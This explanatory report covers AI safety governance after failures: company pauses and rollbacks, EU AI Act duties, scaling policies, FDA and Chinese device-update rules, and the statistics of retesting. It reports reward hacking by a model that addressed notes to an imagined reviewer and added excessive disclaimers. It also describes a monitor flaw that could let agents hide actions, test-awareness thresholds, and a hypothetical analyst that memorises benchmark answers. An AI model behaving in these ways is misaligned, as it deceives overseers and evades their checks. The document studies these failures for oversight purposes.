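Pausing particular environments is the right response if they are the cause and the company can identify them. Anthropic's record of identifying faulty environments is mixed. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month because it was creating them faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of them for faults and reinstated each one only after repair. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use. The summer pause relied on a similar sorting into higher and lower risk, so a high-risk environment misclassified as lower risk would have kept running.

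Anthropic had used a rollback in February, on a much smaller scale. While training a model called Mythos Preview, staff noticed it addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. They returned to a copy from before it learned these habits, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments to keep it from learning them again. The post does not report a later measurement of whether the habits came back. Because staff found the problem early, the rollback lost little work, whereas OpenAI had far more to lose when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of its planned launch.

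### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation.

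The guidelines would require a developer to show that it trains the model in ways that discourage misbehaviour, can contain the model, and monitors it in real time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. They would therefore not have governed the decision to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed summary in Chinese, explains who would decide on a training run. A colleague who did not help write the safety case looks for holes in it and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues had left open who should hold such power. Because one veto is enough, a run is easier to stop than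 to continue, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which has an interest in getting the model.

The proposal also contains a graded trigger. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the developer must activate a plan to pause all related runs. The scope of a pause therefore depends on how many runs are in doubt, which is a better basis than the scale of public outcry over a recent incident. OpenAI also wants thresholds that block a run if a model too often recognises that it is being tested. Neither Bu nor The Indian Express gives values for these thresholds or for the time limit on alerts.

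### Who confirms that training may resume

OpenAI itself judged that it had met its conditions, and it announced the 1 October restart three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety evaluator, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two evaluators it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

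Barez welcomed the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra but said that such choices should not rest solely on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision one small step. He told the Science Media Centre that slowing down "isn't the point", since companies talk about it while little changes, and that governments should set enforceable limits. Mother Jones reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards that a third party has approved.

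These critics have a strong case on the conditions for resuming. A company that has stopped its most valuable work loses ground to its rivals every day, and tired people can convince themselves that they have met a standard like "strong enough to contain models". An outside evaluator with access to the systems could at least confirm that the shutdown works and that the listed repairs exist. These checks might have added a week or more to the 11-day pause.

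OpenAI has acknowledged the pressure from competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, says that OpenAI wants all leading developers to prove their safeguards at agreed thresholds before they go further. The proposal does not specify the exact threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass the first check.

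## What EU law and company frameworks require after a failure

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework describing what they are willing to do. The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes some responses compulsory, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers of the most advanced models can comply with the Act.

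### High-risk systems

Many of the AI Act's rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or an AI component that keeps a medical device safe. Suppose an update to a ranking tool makes it reject older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, the provider must act immediately once it has reason to consider that the tool does not conform to the Act, so it cannot wait for proof. It must bring the tool into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the employers who use the tool. If the fault endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

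Under the Act, withdrawing a system means stopping its further supply, while recalling it means taking it back from customers or switching it off for them. Bringing it into conformity could mean a narrow correction, a rollback or retraining. Article 20 requires the provider to act fast, but it does not rank these options or tie any of them to a test result, so the provider largely chooses how to respond.

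### When a repair needs a new assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it needs a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Providers assess many systems themselves, and an outside body assesses the others.

Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change to a system already on the market is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The Act sets no numerical threshold for the effect on compliance.

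The provider of the ranking tool could probably return to the previously assessed version without a new assessment. Retraining the tool on different data would probably require one, because the provider had not planned the retraining and it could change the error rate for every group of applicants. Retraining is already the slowest repair, and the law makes it slower. This is reasonable because a retrained system is largely new, but it gives a provider in a hurry a reason to patch the old version instead.

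A provider can avoid some of this delay by planning. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in its technical documentation. If the ranking tool learns from recruiters' decisions, the provider could record how often it will learn, from which data, and how far the error rate for any age group may move. Updates within those limits would need no new assessment. The exemption mentions only systems that keep learning, but other providers can point to the words "foreseen or planned" in the definition. US regulators similarly approve some changes to medical devices in advance.

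### What the Commission can demand

General-purpose models, which underlie products such as chatbots, have separate rules. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request risk reduction only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. It may begin with a structured dialogue and make any commitments the provider offers binding. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

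Article 93 does not require the Commission to try a mild measure before a severe one, although the general EU principle of proportionality favours doing so.

### Dates after the 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Provision | Subject | Applies from |
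|---|---|---|
| Article 3(23) | Definition of substantial modification | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 20 | Corrective action for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 43(4) | New assessment after a substantial modification | 2 August 2026 on paper; in practice, with the high-risk requirements |
| Article 93 | Commission requests to providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |

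The Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the Act gives the same two dates for Article 20. The amendments did not change the date on which the section containing Article 43 applies, but there is nothing to assess until the requirements themselves apply.

If a high-risk system is on the market before the new dates, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Retraining an old system may therefore bring it under the Act for the first time, which is another reason to prefer a patch.

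A new rule makes a system's legality depend on whether its safeguards work. From 2 December 2026, a company may not supply a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent such output, and the company must correct misuse that it observes or others report. If an update breaks an image generator's filter, the system may become illegal to supply until the company repairs the filter. The regulation again sets no failure rate, and under a recital, measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output are enough.

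### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the Code's signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies have an incentive to sign because regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. The Future of Life Institute reproduces the safety chapter as *Safety & Security Chapter*.

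A company that follows the chapter sorts each major risk, such as help with biological weapons, into tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company also describes the safeguards each tier would require. It chooses how much risk to accept, but CSET points out that it must do so in advance. It can still revise its framework, but it must record how and why and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days.

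The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests may miss what a model can do and users may get around the safeguards. If it finds the risk unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will be, it has to make the risk acceptable before it proceeds with developing, releasing or using the model. The chapter lists what this involves:

- withholding the model, restricting its availability, withdrawing it or recalling it, "as necessary"
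- adding safety or security measures
- identifying, analysing and judging the risks again

These steps are cumulative, so a company can't repair a filter and skip the new assessment. They are not in order of severity, and under the words "as necessary" the company decides how far to limit access. The chapter's examples of safety measures include cleaning the training data, filtering answers, training the model to refuse, and giving access only to vetted users. These aren't ranked either, and the chapter doesn't tie any of them to a particular test result. Neither list includes returning to an earlier version, though a company could withdraw a faulty version that way.

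The chapter is more exact about when a company must assess risk. The company must do so before it first puts a model on the market, and again whenever something materially undermines its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. Further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a serious incident or a near miss may have this effect. If the company deliberately makes such a change, it must finish a full assessment before releasing the change. In other cases, it must update its report to the AI Office within "a reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

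The report must state the foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for the model would no longer hold. A company could set a clear trigger, such as a filter blocking fewer than 95% of a fixed set of dangerous requests. It could also write something vague, and the public would rarely know. CSET criticises the chapter for requiring companies to publish summaries of these reports only under limited conditions.

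### Anthropic and the promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, had a much stricter rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

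Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, justifies the change by citing competition. If one developer pauses while others train and release models without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic accepts that this has not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It also found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid.

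Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing personally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". They have good reasons. Every developer can say that its rivals would carry on, and if they all act on that, nobody stops. A promise that depends on what rivals do is also weakest when competition is fiercest and companies are most tempted to release a model too early. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The old promise was therefore weaker than it looked, but breaking it required a public change of policy. Anthropic can now go ahead without one.

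Anthropic's current policy requires delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Otherwise, delay is optional, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" it.

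Anthropic's policy defines a highly capable model as one that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double speed, one year would bring two years' progress, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. These numbers measure what models can do, and the policy gives no number for how badly a safeguard may fail before the company must act.

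Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy relied more on numbers. The 2023 version required tests every three months and a sixfold margin of scale before the next danger level. In an October 2024 review, kept on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that one round of tests had been three days late. It had also not designed some tests to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. It then extended the interval to six months and replaced the fixed margin with more general requirements. The change is defensible because a wrong number can give false confidence, but outsiders now have less to check the company against.

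In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' or developers' work, as it had promised for models of that strength. This was a mild response to an uncertain result, since the company had to explain its reasoning but did not have to stop.

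At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. Requiring this extra approval is sensible because the argument could be used to excuse almost anything, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

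Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says Anthropic had activated part of the policy by November, shortly before its stock market listing. The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. Their complaint covers more than the February change, because a company can follow every step of the current policy and still take part in that race.

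### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to a graded trigger. A model with "high" capability in an area such as hacking needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards should be. If an internal advisory group finds the safeguards inadequate, it can recommend stronger ones or different conditions of release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

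OpenAI describes most of its capability levels in words, but the critical level for self-improvement includes a number. A model can reach it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping that up for several months. As in Anthropic's policy, the number measures capability, not the failure of a safeguard. OpenAI's stopping rule is firmer than Anthropic's, but OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly and judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully increase.

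Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework uses alert thresholds meant to warn the company before a model reaches a dangerous capability. Once a model reaches a dangerous capability that people could misuse, the company needs a safety case, and it can make the model generally available only after a governance body finds the case adequate. An inadequate safeguard should therefore block a launch. The framework does not give numerical values for the alert thresholds. If a released model's safeguards fail, the framework provides for a review of the safety case but sets no fixed point at which the company must withdraw the model.

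### A filter that stops working after an update

Suppose a company trains its chatbot further, and the new version phrases its answers about viruses differently. A filter that used to block 99% of answers that could help someone make a biological weapon now blocks only 70%. If users request such answers 200 times a day and the model always complies, the number that get past the filter rises from 2 a day to 60. The company discovers this four days after the release, and the filter still works with the previous version.

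Under the Code, the company should have caught the fault before release if the update was a material change. A full assessment has to consider whether safeguards work, so it would probably have included testing the filter with the new model. But the company makes the initial decision about whether a routine update is material. If it considers this one minor, it may run only lighter automated tests, which may not cover the filter.

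Once the company knows about the fault, the chapter requires it to assess the risk again, because the fault undermines its case for the model. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. On a strict reading, keeping the model available counts as proceeding, so the company would have to restrict or withdraw it in the meantime. The company might reply that its monitoring and account bans keep the risk acceptable while it repairs the filter. The company itself wrote the criteria that determine whether 60 dangerous answers a day are too many. The Commission could disagree and request a restriction, but the company might already have repaired the filter by the time the Commission had evaluated the model.

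If the company were Anthropic, it would also have broken its policy's commitment to keep filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which it trained to recognise dangerous content using a written set of rules. The required remedy is weaker than that commitment, because Anthropic must either keep its safeguards in line with its latest risk report or track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in the next report. Reports are due every three to six months. Anthropic should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but this does not apply to temporary changes. An employee who considers the fault a breach can report it, and the company must then investigate promptly and correct a confirmed breach in proportion to its seriousness. The policy sets no deadline for repairing the filter and no failure rate that would require Anthropic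 to restrict the model.

Anthropic's non-binding 2024 plan is more practical. When someone finds a way around a safeguard, staff start work on a patch. If they cannot apply one immediately, they can change the model's prompt to reinforce its limits, and they pass difficult cases to human reviewers. This is a graded response, but it does not include restriction or rollback. In this example, a rollback would be the best first step because it would return the filter to 99% while staff worked on a repair. Neither the Code nor Anthropic's policy requires the company to check whether an earlier version would be safer.

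Anthropic has a tool that could help it find such faults before release. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that by October the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, and had compared it with the attacks that outside participants found for rewards. The company could run this system on every candidate and set an acceptance criterion, such as requiring the filter to stop at least 98% of the attacks it stopped on the released version.

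## Medical devices: changes approved in advance

A chatbot developer can usually lower its own acceptance criteria without asking anyone outside the company. In the United States, manufacturers of AI medical devices can agree their criteria with a regulator beforehand. They write a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make to a device and how they will test them. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can release those changes without a new application.

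Without a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer generally has to apply again before making any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) reports 53,315 supplementary applications for the 1,678 devices of all kinds that had passed through the FDA's strictest route by the end of 2024, or about 32 per device. Congress gave the plans a legal basis in December 2022.

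The FDA's current guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), published in August. It recommends the same three-part plan as the December 2024 edition, which sets out the details. The August edition also has a decision chart and example scenarios, according to a law firm's summary by Brown and Szewczyk (2025), *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Manufacturers may take a different approach from the guidance if it satisfies the law, but the FDA expects those with an authorised plan to follow that plan.

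### The three parts of a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms while still detecting real emergencies.

The first part of the plan, the description of modifications, would specify this retraining and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. It would also state how often the device will be updated, whether software or a person will install the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These changes must keep the device within its intended use.

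In the modification protocol, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install the update. It also sets the acceptance criteria and statistical tests, and explains how it will keep the test data away from the model's developers. It has to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version.

The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. It must also cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Such an assessment might have helped OpenAI in April 2025, when it combined several changes to GPT-4o that had each looked beneficial separately.

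### A retraining that passes

The FDA's example for the intensive care software has two acceptance criteria. Needless alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity (the share of real emergencies the software detects) must stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. The FDA uses letters in place of numbers, so the figures here are invented.

Suppose the original software detects 900 of 1,000 emergencies in the test recordings, and the plan allows sensitivity, the share of emergencies detected, to fall by at most 3 percentage points. The retrained model detects 890. It misses 45 emergencies that the original caught and catches 35 that the original missed. The measured loss is 1 point, but another set of recordings might give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a loss of 2.75 points to a gain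 of 0.75. Even the largest loss in that range is under 3 points, so the model passes on sensitivity.

If needless alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can release the model without a new application to the FDA. It documents the change in its own quality system, updates the labelling and informs users.

The permission covers only what the plan describes. In a second version of the example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The manufacturer needs a new application, because the plan included neither the new use nor a way to test it. The FDA also requires a new application when the test method changes. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one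 in the protocol.

The decision chart and the protocol rules together give these outcomes:

| Situation | What the manufacturer does |
|---|---|
| The plan includes the change, and the manufacturer follows the protocol and meets the criteria | Releases and documents it |
| The change misses its criteria for a reason related to the plan | Records the failure and does not release the change |
| The change misses its criteria for a reason unrelated to the plan | May test again |
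| The plan includes the change, but the manufacturer departs from the protocol | Probably needs a new application before release |
| The plan does not include the change | Applies the ordinary rules, which require a new application for significant changes |

### A retraining that misses its criteria

The FDA recommends that manufacturers promise in every protocol that if a change has an "unresolvable failure", such as missing its acceptance criteria, they will record the failure and not implement the change. A failure counts as resolvable only if a root cause analysis shows that it is unrelated to specific aspects of the plan, in which case the manufacturer may repeat the performance test.

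The FDA does not give examples of unrelated causes. A test computer that corrupted some of the recordings would probably qualify, but a model that the manufacturer trained as planned and that detects too few emergencies would not.

A failure caused by chance is harder to classify. Suppose the test had used only 200 emergencies, of which the original detected 180 and the retrained model 178. The measured loss is again 1 point, but with so few cases the confidence interval might extend to a loss of about 5 points, and the model would fail even though it may be sound. If the plan specified 200 cases, the small test is part of the plan, and the manufacturer should ask the FDA to approve a larger one. But a manufacturer could also argue that it may test again because an analysis found nothing wrong with the plan. The guidance does not settle this, and a manufacturer that repeats a test until a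 candidate passes will eventually release a bad one.

Retesting a failed candidate also differs from training a new one. The guidance bars the failed change from release but does not limit how many new candidates a manufacturer may train under the plan. However, the FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent developers from learning too much about those data.

The FDA lists "failure to meet pre-specified performance criteria" among possible deviations from a plan, and says that deviations generally make a device "adulterated and misbranded", and therefore illegal to sell. The sensible reading is that this applies to a manufacturer that releases the failed version, because one that records the failure and keeps the old version in use has followed its protocol. The FDA also states that choosing not to make a planned change is not a deviation.

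A failed candidate can still reach patients by the ordinary route. The manufacturer can submit a new application to the FDA and argue that the candidate's benefits justify the result. The manufacturer can also ask the FDA to change the criterion it failed, although most changes to a plan need a new application too. Either way, the FDA has to agree before the release.

The FDA's rule is therefore strict, but it applies to each change separately, so if a plan covers both retraining and support for new X-ray machines, the manufacturer may be able to drop one and release the other, provided it has tested the version it actually releases.

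### Faults in a device already in use

If the manufacturer was retraining the software because its performance had declined, for example after hospitals changed their sensors, rejecting the retrained version leaves a deteriorating device in use. The manufacturer then has to address the decline under other rules.

Part 806 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations distinguishes between correcting and removing a device already in use. A correction is a repair, modification, adjustment, relabelling, destruction or inspection that leaves the device where people use it. A removal means taking the device somewhere else for any of the same purposes. A manufacturer that patches monitors in 300 hospitals over the internet is making a correction, but if the hospitals ship the monitors back to the factory for the patch, that is a removal.

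The legal term "correction" is much broader than "narrow correction". Under Part 806, it includes a remote rollback and the remote installation of a completely retrained model to remedy a fault. Part 806 separates corrections from removals by whether the device is physically moved, which matters for hardware but is a poor measure of how drastically the manufacturer has changed the software.

The manufacturer must report a correction or removal to the FDA within 10 working days of starting it if the purpose is to reduce a risk to health, or to remedy a violation of the law that may present such a risk. Otherwise it must keep a record of why it did not report. Part 806 exempts changes that only improve a device's performance or quality, so a planned retraining of a sound device would normally need no report. The exemption does not apply if the manufacturer uses the same retraining to stop the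 device from missing emergencies. An authorised plan may spare the manufacturer a new marketing application, but the manufacturer must still report the correction.

The guidance on change control plans covers the response to such a fault in less detail. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will monitor devices and respond to unexpected deficiencies, and whether they will have criteria or a plan for rolling back an update, "if applicable". It does not recommend a level of harm that should trigger a rollback, though a manufacturer could set one in its protocol.

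### China's test of statistical significance

China's National Medical Products Administration regulates AI devices from the first requirements to software updates, as Liu and Yu (2026) describe in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. It treats a data-driven change, one that comes from new training data alone, as major and requires fresh approval if the change makes a statistically significant difference to performance. Otherwise the change is minor, and the manufacturer can handle it within its own quality system.

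By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Significance depends on the number of test cases as well as the size of the difference.

Suppose a manufacturer tests an old and a new version of its software on the same 20,000 scans of patients with a disease. The old version detects 18,000 cases and the new one detects 18,060, so sensitivity rises from 90% to 90.3%. The new version catches 300 cases that the old one missed, but misses 240 that the old one caught. A difference this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the change counts as major even though the improvement is slight.

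Now suppose another manufacturer has only 60 such scans. Its old version detects 54 cases and its new version detects 48, missing 9 that the old one detected and finding 3 that the old one missed. Sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%, which could seriously harm patients. But if the two versions were equally sensitive, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time, so the change counts as minor.

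The rule thus gives manufacturers a reason to keep their test sets small. The Chinese guideline offers some protection because it calls for evidence about the test data. For models whose reasoning people cannot inspect, it also calls for an analysis of how factors such as equipment and disease type affect performance. Liu and Yu cite software for detecting narrowed coronary arteries, whose developers used data from 45 hospitals and examined results by sex, age, region and type of scanner. Such analyses can reveal a loss of performance that the average does not show. But each group has fewer cases than the whole test set, so a serious loss in one group is even less likely to be statistically significant.

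A non-inferiority margin handles both examples better. With a margin of 3 points, the version tested on 20,000 scans would pass easily. The version tested on 60 would fail, because its true loss could be as large as 21 points. The manufacturer has to show that any loss is small, which is harder with a small test set. An advantage of the Chinese rule is that nobody has to choose a margin, so a manufacturer cannot negotiate a generous one.

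### How much advance approval guarantees

In the United States, the manufacturer proposes the margin and has an interest in a loose one, because a failed candidate wastes the work that went into it. The FDA's main protection is its power to refuse. Before authorising a plan, it must find that the device meets the legal standard with each planned change included. It asks what clinical considerations support the criteria, and wants a justification if the criteria differ from those for the original device. If the FDA and the manufacturer cannot agree, the FDA may authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan.

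This is a stronger check than the EU's Code of Practice, which lets the company choose how much risk to accept. It is also easier to apply to a device with one job, such as an intensive care alarm, than to a chatbot. The alarm either sounds during an emergency or does not, but a regulator would struggle to agree on a margin for each of the thousands of subjects a chatbot answers questions about.

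Even for a device with one job, a reviewer may find it hard to judge whether a margin is too loose. In the intensive care example, a loss of 3 points means 30 more missed emergencies in every 1,000. This might be worthwhile if nurses had begun to ignore the alarm because it sounded needlessly all day, but not if they already responded to every alarm.

The FDA's examples show what kinds of criteria it may accept but not how strict they should be, because they give no values. In one example, software that highlights abnormalities in shoulder ultrasounds has to become significantly better at both finding them and ruling them out. In another, an imaging system for cancer may become faster only if its accuracy stays above a fixed level. The FDA says that real plans should be specific whenever possible.

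Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer itself judges whether each update complies. The FDA wants a summary of past updates when the manufacturer next applies for something else, but it does not intend to review again whether those updates were adequate. If it discovers the manufacturer has departed from the plan, it can seek a court order or have the devices seized. Advance approval therefore protects well against a manufacturer that would openly lower its standards after a bad result, but much less well against one that runs the agreed test carelessly.

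Little published evidence shows how strict the authorised thresholds are. Carvalho and colleagues found that only 15 of the 1,016 AI devices the FDA had authorised by the end of 2024 had a change control plan. The FDA recommends that public summaries include the performance requirements for planned changes, but manufacturers may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Liu and Yu report a similar problem in China, where only a limited number of approved devices have public information about their submissions. For one breast ultrasound device, the public summary covered sensitivity and specificity but not how the manufacturer had traced its requirements through design and testing.

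Failed candidates are even harder to study because manufacturers record them in their own files. If the FDA published how many candidates each manufacturer tested under its plan and how many failed, outsiders could at least see which thresholds had ever stopped a release.

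## Repeated testing: false alarms, retests and gradual decline

A developer whose candidate fails a test can run the test again. A retest can correct a false alarm, which is a failed test on a version that meets the requirement. But it also gives an unsafe version another chance at a false pass, which is a passed test on a version that does not meet the requirement. The FDA's guidance does not settle when a device manufacturer may retest after a failure that looks like chance.

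### Three calculations

Suppose a developer runs 20 independent safety tests on every candidate, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. A sound candidate passes all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so a developer who rejected every candidate that failed any test would reject about 64% of the sound ones.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers in 2% of cases, and the acceptance criterion allows none in a test of 100 cases. The model passes with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. If the developer may try again with 100 fresh cases each time, the model has a 51% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, although nobody has improved it.

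Even a perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that gives harmful answers in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without one, so no failures in 300 cases puts the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of cases, so a developer who wants to claim fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. This supports OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra's clean test results.

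### What a retest does to each error

The table compares six rules for two hypothetical models, an unsafe one that gives harmful answers in 2% of cases and a sound one that does so in 0.2%. Each test attempt uses new cases.

| Rule | Unsafe model passes | Sound model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cases, none harmful | 13% | 18% |
| 100 cases, at most 1 harmful | 40% | 2% |
| 100 cases, none harmful, one retest after a failure | 25% | 3% |
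| 100 cases, none harmful, up to five attempts | 51% | Under 0.1% |
| 100 cases, none harmful, must pass twice | 2% | 33% |
| 300 cases, at most 2 harmful | 6% | 2% |

Only the last rule gives both fewer false passes and fewer false alarms than the first, and it does so by using more cases. A stricter criterion or a compulsory second pass reduces false passes but causes more false alarms. A looser criterion or a second chance does the reverse.

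A graded rule can save some testing by using a larger test only after a first failure. That failure would pause the release and lead to a 300-case test, with its size and limit fixed beforehand. The sound model would then fail less than 1% of the time. The unsafe model would still pass 18% of the time, mostly through luck on the first test, so the first test shouldn't be too small. The developer should also add up the results of all attempts. Over five attempts, the unsafe model would give about 10 harmful answers in 500 cases, which should raise concern.

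The same trade-off applies to the battery of 20 tests. The developer can bring the combined false alarm rate just below 5% by lowering each test's rate to 0.25%, but each test will then miss more real faults unless it uses more cases.

A clean retest doesn't cancel a single severe failure, such as advice on lethal doses to a suicidal user.

### Using the same cases again

The chatbot described earlier gave 3 harmful answers to 500 prompts when the criterion allowed 1. If engineers add a filter that recognises only those three prompts, the chatbot will pass the same test with no harmful answers. But its failure rate on other prompts will still be about 0.6%, so it would have only a 20% chance of passing on 500 new ones.

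Test cases can lose their value even if developers never see them. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) warns that developers who adapt each new version to earlier results gradually learn about the test data. For example, a developer who sees scores by topic can keep the changes that raised the score for medical questions and drop the rest. After 30 rounds, the model may do well on those test questions but few others.

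The paper proposes telling the developer only whether each version passed. Three pass-or-fail answers can form at most eight sequences, so a statistician can allow for every path the developer might have taken. This makes some reuse of the test cases valid, which matters when each case needs a doctor's diagnosis, but the developer doesn't learn what went wrong. A company that wants to repair faults therefore needs two sets of cases, one to learn from and one that it keeps hidden for the release decision.

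*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes an extreme case. Its AI analysts decide, for example, whether a drug trial has shown what its sponsor claims. An analyst could copy the correct decision for every stored test case and approve the claim on all other data. It would pass the benchmark every time but approve every false claim it met afterwards.

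### Choosing the best of many candidates

Developers often train several candidates and release the one with the best score. That score tends to overstate how good the candidate is, because it is partly due to luck. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a developer with 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the permitted limit. When the developer could release any candidate that passed a test with a nominal 5% error rate, it released one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the 100 candidates reduced this to 3.0%. Alternatively, a developer can use one set of data to choose a single candidate, then test only that one on fresh data.

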